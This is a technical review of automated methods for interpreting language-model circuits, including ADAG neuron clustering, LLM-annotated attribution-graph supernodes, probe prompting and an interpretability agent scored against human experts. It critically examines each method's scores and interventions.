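Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words but affect the output differently, with an input cosine of 0.8 and an output cosine of 0.2. Their similarity is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32, whereas a plain mean would give 0.5. The harmonic mean is high only if both cosines are high. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, the output cosine may be negative, and the similarity is then set to 0 however well the inputs match. Without this rule, the two neurons could be grouped together and their effects would cancel out, so silencing the group would wrongly suggest that neither neuron mattered.

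ADAG then averages the similarity over all prompts on which both neurons remain after pruning. If the two never appear in the same graph, their similarity is set to 0. The average is not weighted by the number of prompts, so two neurons that appear together once, with a similarity of 0.9, are treated as more similar than two that appear together on 30 prompts with an average of 0.6.

The next step, spectral clustering, treats the neurons as a network in which similarities are the strengths of the links. With S as the matrix of similarities and D as a diagonal matrix that holds each neuron's total similarity to the others, the researchers compute

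L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

and take the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. These give every neuron k coordinates, in which strongly linked neurons lie close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the neurons into k groups.

Arora and colleagues compared this procedure with alternatives on 50 questions about state capitals. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output. When they applied k-means directly to the profiles, 10.3 per cent of same-group pairs did, and a few huge groups contained most of the neurons. The procedure is a clear improvement over k-means, though much of the improvement comes from the similarity formula, which gives opposed neurons a similarity of 0.

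The groups are less distinct than their labels may suggest. Their silhouette score, which measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group, was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. One variant reached 0.27, but its groups were far less even in size. These measures all come from the attribution profiles, so they can't show that a group corresponds to a step in the model's computation.

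### Writing a label and scoring it

ADAG averages the profiles of the neurons in a group and produces separate descriptions of the group's inputs and outputs. For the inputs, an "explainer" model receives the prompts with the highest-attribution tokens marked and writes a description. A "simulator" model receives the description and the unmarked prompts, and predicts a value for every token. Both are small models that Transluce, the research organisation behind ADAG, had trained earlier to describe single neurons. For the outputs, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 does both jobs. As explainer, it receives scores from −10 to 10 for how strongly the group promotes or suppresses each candidate next token. As simulator, it predicts those scores from the description.

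The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted values p and the true values t:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²)

The bars denote averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true values, and 0 means they have no linear relation. This method is the explainer–simulator method OpenAI introduced for single neurons, but it uses attribution profiles instead of activations.

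A description can score well under this method even if it is too broad. Suppose 100 tokens include 5 mentions of "Dallas" and 5 of "Houston", and a group responds equally to each mention of "Dallas" and to nothing else. If the description is "large Texan cities", the simulator will also predict activity on "Houston". Half of its positive predictions are then wrong, but the correlation is still 0.69. EleutherAI gives a similar example, a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", where a description that mentions only "stop" can still score highly. This is one reason for alternatives such as detection scores, which test whether a model can use a description to pick out the texts that activate a feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also discusses problems with existing scores and proposes new ones.

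Improving the explainer does not necessarily raise the score. In *Automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that 38 per cent of the descriptions from one automatic labelling system failed, for reasons such as factual errors or misidentifying a feature's effect on the output. They built an agent that could run experiments and revise its descriptions, but it scored about the same as the original system. They could not tell whether the agent was no better or the score was unable to measure the improvement.

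The reader of an ADAG graph sees short labels instead of the descriptions that were scored. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, condenses each pair of descriptions into a label of one to three words, with instructions to be as specific as possible. The paper labels the same group "Los Angeles California" in one table and "state tokens" in another. The input description behind the label "Dallas Texas" mentions Dallas, but also "hard drinks" and "Virginia Beach". Another description begins with the meaningless string "mustacheardownloader", although it scored highest among its candidates.

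Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), who trained the explainer and simulator for single neurons, had warned in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that a trained simulator can learn associations no person would recognise. It may then give high scores to descriptions that people find hard to understand.

### Model against expert

Arora and colleagues went back to the groups people had made by hand for the Dallas graph to test how good the descriptions are. A human expert described the inputs and outputs of eight groups using the same information the explainer received, and the simulator scored both the expert's descriptions and the explainer's.

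| Group | Inputs, model | Inputs, expert | Outputs, model | Outputs, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
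| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

The model and the expert each described inputs better for four groups. The expert's four included all three "say" groups, which promote a certain kind of answer. On outputs, the model did better for seven groups and tied for one. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model's descriptions are about as good as the expert's for inputs and "vastly better" for outputs.

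The comparison is uneven because each of the model's scores is for the best of 20 descriptions, chosen by the same score that the table reports. Scores can vary widely between candidates. In one example from Choi and colleagues, five candidate descriptions of a single neuron scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86.

If an explainer's attempts averaged 0.65, the same as the expert, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the best of 20 would average about 0.80, which is close to the model's result for outputs. Whether picking the best attempt explains the real gap depends on how much the model's 20 scores varied. For inputs, the model's best of 20 only matched the expert, so its typical attempt must have been worse.

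ADAG users get the best of the candidate descriptions, so the table fairly measures what the pipeline can deliver, but it is poorly suited to judging whether the model understands a group better than an expert does. A fairer comparison would let the expert see the scores and revise, then test both sets of descriptions on prompts that neither the expert nor the model had used.

Choi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 100 single neurons. Their expert, one of the authors, could check a description's score and try again, and wrote about three descriptions per neuron, still fewer than the model's 25. The researchers then scored each side's best description on new text, and the model averaged 0.61 to the expert's 0.55. The simulator used for scoring had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which may have favoured the model, so they repeated the scoring with a simulator that hadn't.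 The model still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34. These results make it more plausible that ADAG's model has a real advantage on outputs, but they also suggest that in a more even comparison the advantage would be smaller than the table shows.

Some of ADAG's descriptions of outputs also contain the numbers that the simulator has to predict. One lists "Indianapolis" (−8), "Indiana" (−10) and "Kentucky" (−3) as suppressed by the group. ADAG scores the description on the same prompts that the explainer saw, so the simulator can copy the values. An expert who wrote "suppresses places in the Midwest" would probably score lower, even though that description identifies a pattern that might hold for new questions.

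The groups were also easy to label, because people had selected neurons whose existing descriptions seemed meaningful. Those descriptions came from the same family of automatic methods. A test on eight groups from one prompt, described by one expert, can't show how well ADAG labels the less tidy groups it makes itself.

Automation can be worthwhile even if it doesn't beat an expert. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, the expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, describing all 458,752 MLP neurons in the Llama model once would take about 27,500 hours. The automatic method cost about five cents per neuron.

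### Silencing the groups

Arora and colleagues ran the whole pipeline on the 50 questions and then set the neurons of one group at a time to zero. On the Dallas prompt, the model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5 per cent. Zeroing the group "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7 per cent, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 per cent and "Atlanta" to 11.8 per cent. The model still tended to name a capital or a state but was less certain which state, as expected if the label is right. When they zeroed the group "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 per cent, so it still identified the state but no longer went on to name its capital.

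The other groups provide a rough control. Of the 25 groups in the Dallas graph, 22 left the probability of "Austin" between 94 and 98.4 per cent when silenced. These included groups labelled "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids", which have no obvious connection to a question about Texas.

The same experiment on other prompts shows that a group's label is a poor guide to the size of its effect. On a question whose answer is Sacramento, the group "Los Angeles California" looks like the counterpart of "Dallas Texas". Silencing it left "Sacramento" at 89.1 per cent, only a few points lower than after silencing most other groups. Silencing the more vaguely named "state name bias" brought the answer down to 74.2 per cent.

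A label can also mislead. Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, which answers the Dallas question with "Austin" almost every time. Silencing a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced "Austin" to 1.0 per cent, although the label suggests that the group is irrelevant to Austin. In the text, the researchers call it a "broad capitals supernode", which fits the result better than the label.

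For addition, they traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and divided the neurons into 256 groups. On 18 + 24, neither silencing nor doubling any single group in the graph changed the top answer. The label "sums near 42" fairly describes one group, whose attribution is strong mainly when the sum is around 40 or 140, but silencing that group left "42" at 93.8 per cent. The single-group experiments therefore do not confirm that the group is a necessary step, though it may still contribute. The model seems to add by combining many partial rules, and when one is missing the others may suffice. Testing this would require silencing several groups together.

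Arora and colleagues also tested ADAG on a more practical problem, harmful medical advice from the Llama model, and report that some of the groups strongly affect how often such advice appears.

### From a good label to a correct account

A high label score is evidence that a description predicts a group's profile, but not that the group matters to the answer. Of the eight hand-made groups in the table, "state" has the highest input score for both the expert and the model. But in their earlier paper, the researchers amplified or reversed six of these groups, and "state" was the only one that did not change the model's top answer. "Say Austin" did change it, though it has the lowest of the model's input scores. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had found the same separation in OpenAI's neuron descriptions.

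The output score concerns effects on the answer, but it does not close this gap, because the test uses gradient estimates as its true values. A perfect score means that the description matches those estimates. Only an intervention can show whether they are accurate for the model.

Intervening on a group can show that it affects the output, but not that the account of the whole mechanism is correct. Human readers could test the step from Dallas to Texas because they had put the two in separate groups. ADAG's label "Dallas Texas" suggests that it put both in one group. If so, silencing that group would remove the city and the state together, and "Austin" should become less likely whether the model first infers Texas or links Dallas directly to Austin.

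The profile makes such mergers likely. It records which words activate a neuron and which answers the neuron promotes, but not the neuron's place in the chain between them. A neuron that recognises Dallas and a later one that represents Texas can both get most of their activation from the word "Dallas" and both promote "Austin". Their profiles would be nearly the same even though one neuron feeds into the other. ADAG calculates the edges between neurons, which could distinguish the two, but leaves them out of its similarity measure. The researchers note that users can add other kinds of evidence to the measure.

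Choi and colleagues stated the same limitation for single-neuron descriptions, which in their words cover "the what, not the how". To support an account of the how, a researcher would need a test that distinguishes it from rival accounts, like the last step of the invented Dallas graph session. ADAG does not choose or score such tests.

Arora and colleagues write that ADAG reproduces the earlier findings "without any human needed in the loop at all". People still chose the prompts, the threshold for keeping a neuron and the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals and 256 for addition. Of these choices, the number of groups most affects the explanation a reader gets. If there are too few groups, Dallas and Texas share one label and the intermediate step disappears from the graph. Having too many splits neurons with the same function into separate steps, and silencing any one of them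 may have no visible effect.

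## Naming groups of features from text descriptions and probe prompts

Two simpler pipelines group features without the gradients that Arora and colleagues use in ADAG. One describes each feature in words and has a language model sort the descriptions. The other runs a few related prompts and sorts the features by the words on which they activate.

### Sorting descriptions

In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) looked for the simplest way to annotate a graph that would still give some insight. They used Gemma-2 2B with per-layer transcoders and had OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini do all the annotation. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature in the pruned graph, based on five passages that strongly activate the feature and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. It described one feature in the Dallas graph as "say capital city" because the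 feature is active on words like "in" and "from" before place names and promotes tokens such as "Washington" and "Beijing".

GPT-5 mini then sorts the descriptions in three phases:

1. It receives the 50 features with the most influence on the output, names supernodes and assigns features to them. It may leave a feature ungrouped.
2. It receives the remaining features in batches of 50 and either adds each one to an existing supernode or leaves it ungrouped. It should create new supernodes only rarely.
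3. It reviews the result, drops irrelevant supernodes, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

In every phase, it also sees the prompt and the three next tokens that Gemma considers most likely.

The instructions include much of what an experienced reader knows. Features for Texas and features that promote the word "Texas" must stay in separate groups. A feature for "capital" in the financial sense, which is active on the Dallas prompt, should not go in the group for capital cities. Features for neighbouring Southern states may share a group if Texas has its own.

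Other instructions could do harm. In the first phase, GPT-5 mini must not form groups for grammatical patterns "under any circumstances", but at least four of the 15 prompts in the main evaluation are about grammar. One is "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are". If GPT-5 mini discards the features that track the plural subject, its groups will leave out the mechanism that produces "are".

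A graph with 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05 to annotate, and one with about 585 features costs about $0.60.

### Two detection scores

Patel and colleagues adapted detection scores, which test whether a model can recognise a feature's texts from its description, to groups of features. A language model first combines the descriptions of a group's members into one description of the group, which another call then uses in two tests:

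- *Feature detection*: the model sees ten feature descriptions, one of them from the group, and has to pick that one. Guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time.
- *Text detection*: the model sees ten passages, five of which activate features in the group, and has to pick those five. Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

The wrong options in both tests come from ungrouped features in the same graph. Patel and colleagues compared their supernodes with human-made ones for 15 graphs published with circuit-tracer.

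| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 |
| Pipeline, whole pruned graph | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The paper concludes that the pipeline's supernodes are as interpretable as human ones, or slightly more so. The text scores support the claim that the two are about equally interpretable. The pipeline's lead in feature detection is less convincing because GPT-5 mini formed the groups from feature descriptions, and the test rewards groups whose members have similar descriptions. A person might group two features because they have similar connections in the graph, and would lose points if their descriptions differ. The pipeline has no lead in the text test, which uses the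 original passages instead of descriptions. It kept its lead in feature detection when Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the judges, which rules out a quirk of GPT-5 mini as a judge, but the test still favors groups with similar descriptions.

The jump to 93.4 per cent for the whole graph may have another cause. When GPT-5 mini is given only the top 200 features, relevant features further down the list remain ungrouped and can appear as wrong options. When it sorts every feature, the ungrouped ones are mainly those it classed as irrelevant, which are easy to rule out.

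Neither test takes its wrong options from other supernodes, so the judge would rarely have to tell Texas features from Dallas features. If the pipeline put a few Texas features in the Dallas group, the scores might hardly change.

The judge might also succeed without using the group description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined public data for a related test, in which a model judges whether particular tokens activate a feature. On every such dataset it measured, a simple rule that ignored the explanation beat the stored results of the language-model judges. A similar shortcut could exist here because the pipeline leaves grammatical features ungrouped, so a judge could do well by choosing passages in which the highlighted word is a noun or a name. The low score for random groups does not rule this out, because random groups contain the same mixture of features as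 the wrong options. Reporting the score of the best explanation-free rule next to each judge's score, as the paper proposes, would show whether the judge does better than such a shortcut.

The best reason not to rely on these scores comes from Patel and colleagues' own run of the pipeline on about 200 addition problems. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers by parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. The supernodes for Gemma had names like "plus sign" and "year digits". A language model classified all 1,885 names and judged that 12 described an arithmetic mechanism. Yet on 20 of these graphs the supernodes scored 87 per cent for feature detection and 70 per cent for text detection. Patel and colleagues infer that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything meaningful.

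Gemma may add differently from Claude, so it may not have the missing routes. Even if it does, they would be hard to find from the evidence GPT-5 mini received. Five passages of ordinary text rarely show what a feature does in a sum, and Ameisen and colleagues misread one of their addition features for this reason. ADAG built its profiles from the sums themselves and produced labels such as "sums near 42", though for a different model.

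### Finding Texas in 97 of 100 graphs

The pipeline did much better on questions like the Dallas one. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that ask for the capital of the state or country containing a given place. In 97 of the graphs, the pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas. In two of the other three, people found suitable features that the pipeline had not grouped, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none.

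These results show that the pipeline rarely misses an intermediate step that is present. They provide almost no evidence on whether it would invent one, because only one of the 100 graphs lacked the step. Invention is a real risk because GPT-5 mini receives both the prompt and the likely answers, and it can connect Dallas and Austin to Texas without the graph. The instructions are to take names from the feature descriptions and not from the prompt. Researchers could test whether the model follows them by deleting the Texas features from the list and checking whether a "Texas" group still appears.

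Patel and colleagues also intervened on the supernodes they found. Setting the features to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, even on prompts that Gemma initially answered wrongly. The increase is stronger evidence than the decrease, because many kinds of disruption can make a correct answer less likely but few make it more likely. Patel and colleagues do not report the effect of equal changes to other groups of features, so it is unclear how far the result depends on choosing the right ones.

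The method needs features that can be described in a few words. When the researchers repeated the test with Gemma's MLP neurons as nodes, GPT-5 mini placed 21.6 per cent of them in supernodes, compared with 60.2 per cent of the transcoder features. For the question about the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" supernode and the neuron graph did not. ADAG can group such neurons because it sorts them before they are described.

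### A search through 1,000 graphs

Annotating a graph costs five cents, so researchers can annotate graphs without knowing beforehand which ones deserve attention. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, half of them with the preceding sentence for context. They kept only cases where Gemma's top prediction was the true next word, with a probability of at most 80 per cent, and excluded predictable words such as "the". Annotating the graphs at this price would cost about $50, excluding the later ratings.

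Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, rated each annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including hidden intermediate concepts, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the ratings to select ten graphs for human review and found two of them interesting.

One graph was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the prompt does not mention water, and when Gemma generated more text, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that Gemma was planning ahead. But Gemma could also have needed the idea of a river to predict "Fork" itself, without planning any later word. Suppressing the river features and checking which words change could help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report no such experiment. The other graph,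 for a sentence about an Academy Award, had a separate supernode for each of several award categories that Gemma predicted as likely.

Two interesting graphs out of ten is a useful rate for a researcher looking for leads. But nobody read the other 990 graphs, so the rate doesn't measure how many interesting ones the search missed. If 1 per cent of those were interesting, the search missed about ten, five times as many as it found. Reading a random sample would give an estimate. If people read 100 of the 990 and found nothing, the true share could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, or about 30 graphs.

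The missed graphs would probably not be a random selection either. GPT-5.4 rated the annotations, so a graph with an interesting mechanism but vague labels, such as the labels for addition, would tend to score badly. The criteria also cite known examples, including the Dallas graph, and this favours mechanisms researchers have already seen. GPT-5.4 had to judge whether the supernodes formed a chain of reasoning, but its input template contains supernodes and feature descriptions without any edges. So it could recognise concepts that would make a plausible chain, but could not check whether one led to the next.

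### Testing features on probe prompts

The passages that activate a feature most strongly may not reveal its role in a particular prompt. Birardi and Paulo (2025) measure how features respond to new prompts similar to the original in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. An ICML workshop page lists the paper as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. The tests below come from the June 2026 version, which uses Gemma-2 2B with cross-layer transcoders.

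A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five similarly structured *probe prompts* about them. For the Dallas question, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The pipeline then measures each feature's activation on every word of every probe.

One feature in layer 20 shows why probe prompts help. It is active only on the word "is" in the original prompt, so a reader might take it for a detector of that word. On the probes, it is also active on "as" and "the", and most strongly on a "the" just before "capital". The pipeline names it "Say (capital)".

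Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles:

- *Dictionary*: it peaks on the same content word in at least 80 per cent of the probes.
- *Say X*: it is in layer 7 or later and peaks on function words such as "is". The pipeline takes X from a nearby content word.
- *Relationship*: it is active across much of the sentence without a sharp peak.
- *Concept*: it peaks on several related content words, such as a painter's name and the title of a painting.

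Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The language model is not involved after the probes, so anyone can trace a grouping back to the measurements and rule that produced it. Annotating one graph takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single GPU.

Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds on a few pilot graphs. Moving a threshold by 10 per cent changed the role of at most 1.5 per cent of features, so the exact values matter little. The choice of four roles is more arbitrary, since statistical methods found between 8 and 13 natural clusters in the measurements.

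On the Dallas graph, the pipeline sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, including "Texas", "Dallas" and "Say (Austin)". The human annotation on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes. Grouped features carried 53 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the output for the pipeline and 30 per cent for the human annotation. This measure mostly depends on how many features are grouped. An earlier post about the method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, points out that it hardly changes when the same features are sorted differently. The post reported results for five graphs, with no interventions to support them.

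### Swapping one entity for another

The current version of the paper adds 44,596 interventions meant to make Gemma answer as if the prompt had mentioned something else, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. To replace Indiana with Minnesota, Birardi and Paulo suppress the Indiana supernodes, amplify the Minnesota supernodes from another graph, and check whether Gemma's next few words contain Minnesota's capital. Attention can change during the intervention, so the graph's frozen attention patterns do not guarantee the result.

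The supernodes were compared with two controls. The first used the same number of random features from the same layers. The second used the most influential features in the graphs, adding them until their total influence matched that of the supernodes.

| Subject | Pairs | Supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
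| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% (56 pairs) |

The supernodes clearly contain information about specific answers, except perhaps for painters, where the difference from the most influential features was not statistically significant. But the headline rates are generous, because for each pair Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes, adjusted the strength if an attempt failed, and reported the best result. With all the relevant supernodes at the standard strength, the rate for state capitals was 31.4 per cent.

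The controls also had several attempts, but not the seven combinations. The random rate for state capitals is also hard to interpret. An appendix gives 4.6 per cent for single random sets at the standard strength, and the best of several attempts must be at least that high if the scoring was the same. Both figures are far below the rate for the supernodes.

A smaller experiment compared the pipeline with the human annotation of the Dallas graph. Starting from each of the other 49 states, the researchers tried to make Gemma answer "Austin". The pipeline's supernodes did about as well as the human ones, succeeding for 40 states versus 38. Shuffling the labels on the human features reduced the successes to zero, even with all seven combinations, so repeated attempts alone do not explain the result. The human annotation amplified about four features per attempt on average, compared with about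 97 for the pipeline, which makes it more useful for learning which features carry "Texas".

The random features almost never produced the new capital, but they removed the original one in 83.4 per cent of attempts, almost as often as the supernodes did (92.8 per cent). In the other three subjects, random features removed the original answer more often than the supernodes did. These interventions were much stronger than the ones Patel and colleagues used, but they confirm that suppressing the correct answer is weak evidence that a label is right.

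Some failed swaps exposed inaccurate labels. When Birardi and Paulo amplified features labelled "Kansas", Gemma output Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, they amplified features for the company to get its founder, but Gemma output "Rift", the company's headset. The features seem to have represented the product instead.

The swaps cover only short factual questions in English, on one model. An early version of the pipeline failed on a French prompt about opposites because its rules for function words were written for English. Adding French words to the list of function words restored the grouping.

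### A graph or a list of nodes

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline ignores each feature's layer and token position and the edges between features. The pipeline uses the graph to choose features and rank them by influence, then treats them as a list. Shuffling the edges while keeping the influence scores would not change GPT-5 mini's input. GPT-5 mini can supply the "Texas" box in the Dallas diagram, but its input doesn't show whether the path from Dallas to Austin goes through that box or bypasses it.

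After the sorting, software can restore the edges between any two groups by adding up the connections between their members. A person could then notice a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" in the finished diagram. But a group that contains both early and late features may both influence another group and be influenced by it. The diagram then appears to contain a loop, although effects in the underlying graph run only forwards. Human readers also accept some mixing of early and late features. The hand-made Texas group for Gemma, for example, spans layers 4 to 20. But they can check the individual edges when the order matters, whereas GPT-5 mini has neither the edges nor the layers.

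Birardi and Paulo's rules use somewhat more structure, namely a feature's layer and the words on which it peaks, but they do not use edges to form groups either. Their interventions partly make up for this. When they swapped only the state features and not the city features, Gemma gave the new state's capital in 24.1 per cent of pairs. This is evidence that Gemma can get from a state to its capital, but not that it normally answers this way.

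Patel and colleagues present their pipeline as a way to generate hypotheses, and a well-labelled list may be enough for that. A person could start from the labels or pass them to a system like the one by Tan and colleagues, whose agents do follow edges. Birardi and Paulo propose a similar extension of their own method, in which an agent with a limited number of experiments would choose each new probe based on the last result.

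## Agents compared with human experts on published circuits

Label scores don't measure whether an account of a whole mechanism is correct. One way to test an agent's account is to give the agent a mechanism that human experts have already worked out and compare its conclusions with theirs. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this with six published mechanisms in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent looked competitive with the experts, but they found several reasons to distrust that result when they examined the test.

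The mechanisms are *circuits*, not attribution graphs. In this work, a circuit is a set of attention heads and MLP layers that together perform one task, such as completing an acronym. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern of which positions it draws on. People had already identified the heads and layers in each circuit, so the agent only had to explain what they do.

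Much of this applies to attribution graphs. An agent that reads a graph also has to work out what a component does, test its answer by intervention and group components with the same role. Grading its answers against an expert's raises the same problems. But the study didn't test how well agents follow edges. The agent examined each component separately and received no list of connections, so it never had to trace a path like the one from Dallas to Austin. It also worked mostly on attention heads, and attribution graphs usually leave out how those heads choose where to attend.

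### How the agent studied a head

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. For each component it received prompts from the task, the position in each prompt where the component matters, and some initial measurements. It could then call four tools:

- The *logit lens* turns a component's output directly into probabilities for the next token, as if the later layers did not exist.
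- *Attention patterns* show how much a head draws on each earlier token.
- *Activation patching* replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another, and measures how the model's prediction changes.
- A token counter gives the position of every token, so that the agent can aim its experiments at the right one.

In every round, the agent interpreted the latest results, wrote several competing hypotheses and requested experiments to decide between them. It was required to use patching experiments and told to try its own prompts. When it was satisfied, it wrote a short description of the component that included the main evidence.

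The best-known of the six tasks is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Experts had described head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (written 9.9) as a *name mover*, a head that finds the recipient's name and copies it to the end of the sentence. In the initial measurements of one run printed in the paper, this head already attended strongly to the recipient and promoted that name. The agent then proposed five explanations, from a rule about giving to a simple preference for certain positions, and tried prompts with other verbs, an additional person or a different order of names.

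The agent concluded that the head picks out the recipient after "to" when the recipient is a person, but not when it is a company. Removing the head's contribution lowered the probability of the right name by 8 to 16 percentage points. The agent also wrote that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments could have shown.

After the agent had described every component, another call to Claude grouped the descriptions without running further experiments. It handled each token position separately, because components with the same role usually act at the same position.

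### Marking the agent against the experts

| Task | What the model has to do | Model | Components | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the recipient | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | Add the "O" to "CE" for "Chief Executive Officer" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
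| Coloured objects | Give the colour of one object from a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Name the object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as the judge. It read the agent's explanation and chose which of the experts' group descriptions for that circuit matched it. Haklay and colleagues calculated three accuracies. *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose individual descriptions the judge matched to the right expert group. *Cluster functionality accuracy* applies the same test to the descriptions of the agent's groups:

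accuracy = (1/m) × Σ (correctly matched components in group j / all components in group j)

Here m is the number of groups the agent made, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose the agent makes two groups. The first has four heads, and the judge matches it to "name movers", which is correct for three of them. The second has one head, which is correctly matched. The accuracy is (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875. Groups count equally whatever their size, so an agent can raise its accuracy by splitting off a few easy heads.

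*Component assignment accuracy* is the share of components that the agent and the experts place in matching groups, after their groups are paired one to one to maximize overlap. It doesn't take the descriptions into account, so an agent could score well by grouping the right heads together even if it misunderstands what they do.

The researchers analysed every component three times and sorted each set of descriptions five times. On average, the agent came fairly close to the experts on all three measures but did not match them consistently.

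"Fairly close" needs a baseline for comparison, because much of the answer is easy to guess for some of these circuits. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 entries in the experts' table belong to one group, so a judge that always chose that group would be right 62.5 per cent of the time. In the greater-than circuit, one expert group consists of all the attention heads and the other of all the MLP layers, so an agent could reproduce that grouping from the components' names.

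### More experiments, about the same score

As a baseline, Haklay's team gave the same Claude model a fixed set of results on ten prompts and asked for a description in a single pass. The results included logit lens outputs, attention patterns and patching with randomly chosen alternative prompts. The agent did about as well as this baseline, although it made 6,382 tool calls in total, an average of 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds for each component analysis.

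One likely reason is that the test measures only part of what the agent finds out. The judge only has to pick one of two to seven roles, and in the recorded run on head 9.9, the agent's first look at the data was enough for that. In later rounds, the agent established where the description applies, for example to people but not to companies. The expert description of name movers has no such condition, so testing for it did not improve the agent's score. Haklay and colleagues regard this ability to test and refine hypotheses as a key advantage of the agent that their scores cannot measure.

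Another possibility is that the extra experiments did not improve the explanations. Work on single features gives mixed evidence for this. Parkhamchuk and Payne's feature-describing agent also did no better than a fixed pipeline, but human experts with Neuronpedia's full set of tools scored lower than both, so the scoring method may be flawed.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that their agent's revised descriptions usually ranked above its first attempt, mostly because the agent added missing conditions or narrowed labels that were too broad. Most of the gain came in the first one or two rounds. But they compared a single first attempt with the best of several revisions, so some improvement would be likely even if the revisions were only fresh attempts.

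Claude's prior knowledge could also explain why the two systems performed similarly. Both used the same model, and if it could guess a component's role from the task and a little data, more data would add little. Whichever explanation is right, the result doesn't justify making 14 calls per component just to choose from a short list of known roles. An agent that has to report when its description fails would still need those calls.

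### When the expert may be wrong

When agents are scored against experts, every disagreement counts as the agent's error. Haklay and colleagues investigated some disagreements and found the published account doubtful. In the Pythia circuit, experts had labelled head 2.6 a *previous-token head*, which attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. The researchers then checked the head on 150 examples of general text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of them.

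The label still has some basis despite that figure, because a head with no such preference would attend most to the previous token much less often in all but very short texts. The original researchers were also describing the head's role in IOI sentences, where it may behave more regularly than it does on general text. But the label is incomplete, so an agent that reports the exceptions may be more accurate than the expert and still not get credit.

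The case against the expert labels is stronger for entity tracking. The prompts list which object is in which box, and the model must then name the object in one box. The experts called 40 heads *value fetchers*, which should attend to the correct object and copy its name to the end. Haklay's team tested all 40 on 500 examples, and only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time. Head 15.5 attended most strongly to it in 90 per cent of cases, head 24.5 in 17 per cent and head 14.13 in 2 per cent. In 66 per cent of cases, the logit lens showed head 24.5 promoting a wrong object from the prompt above every other token.

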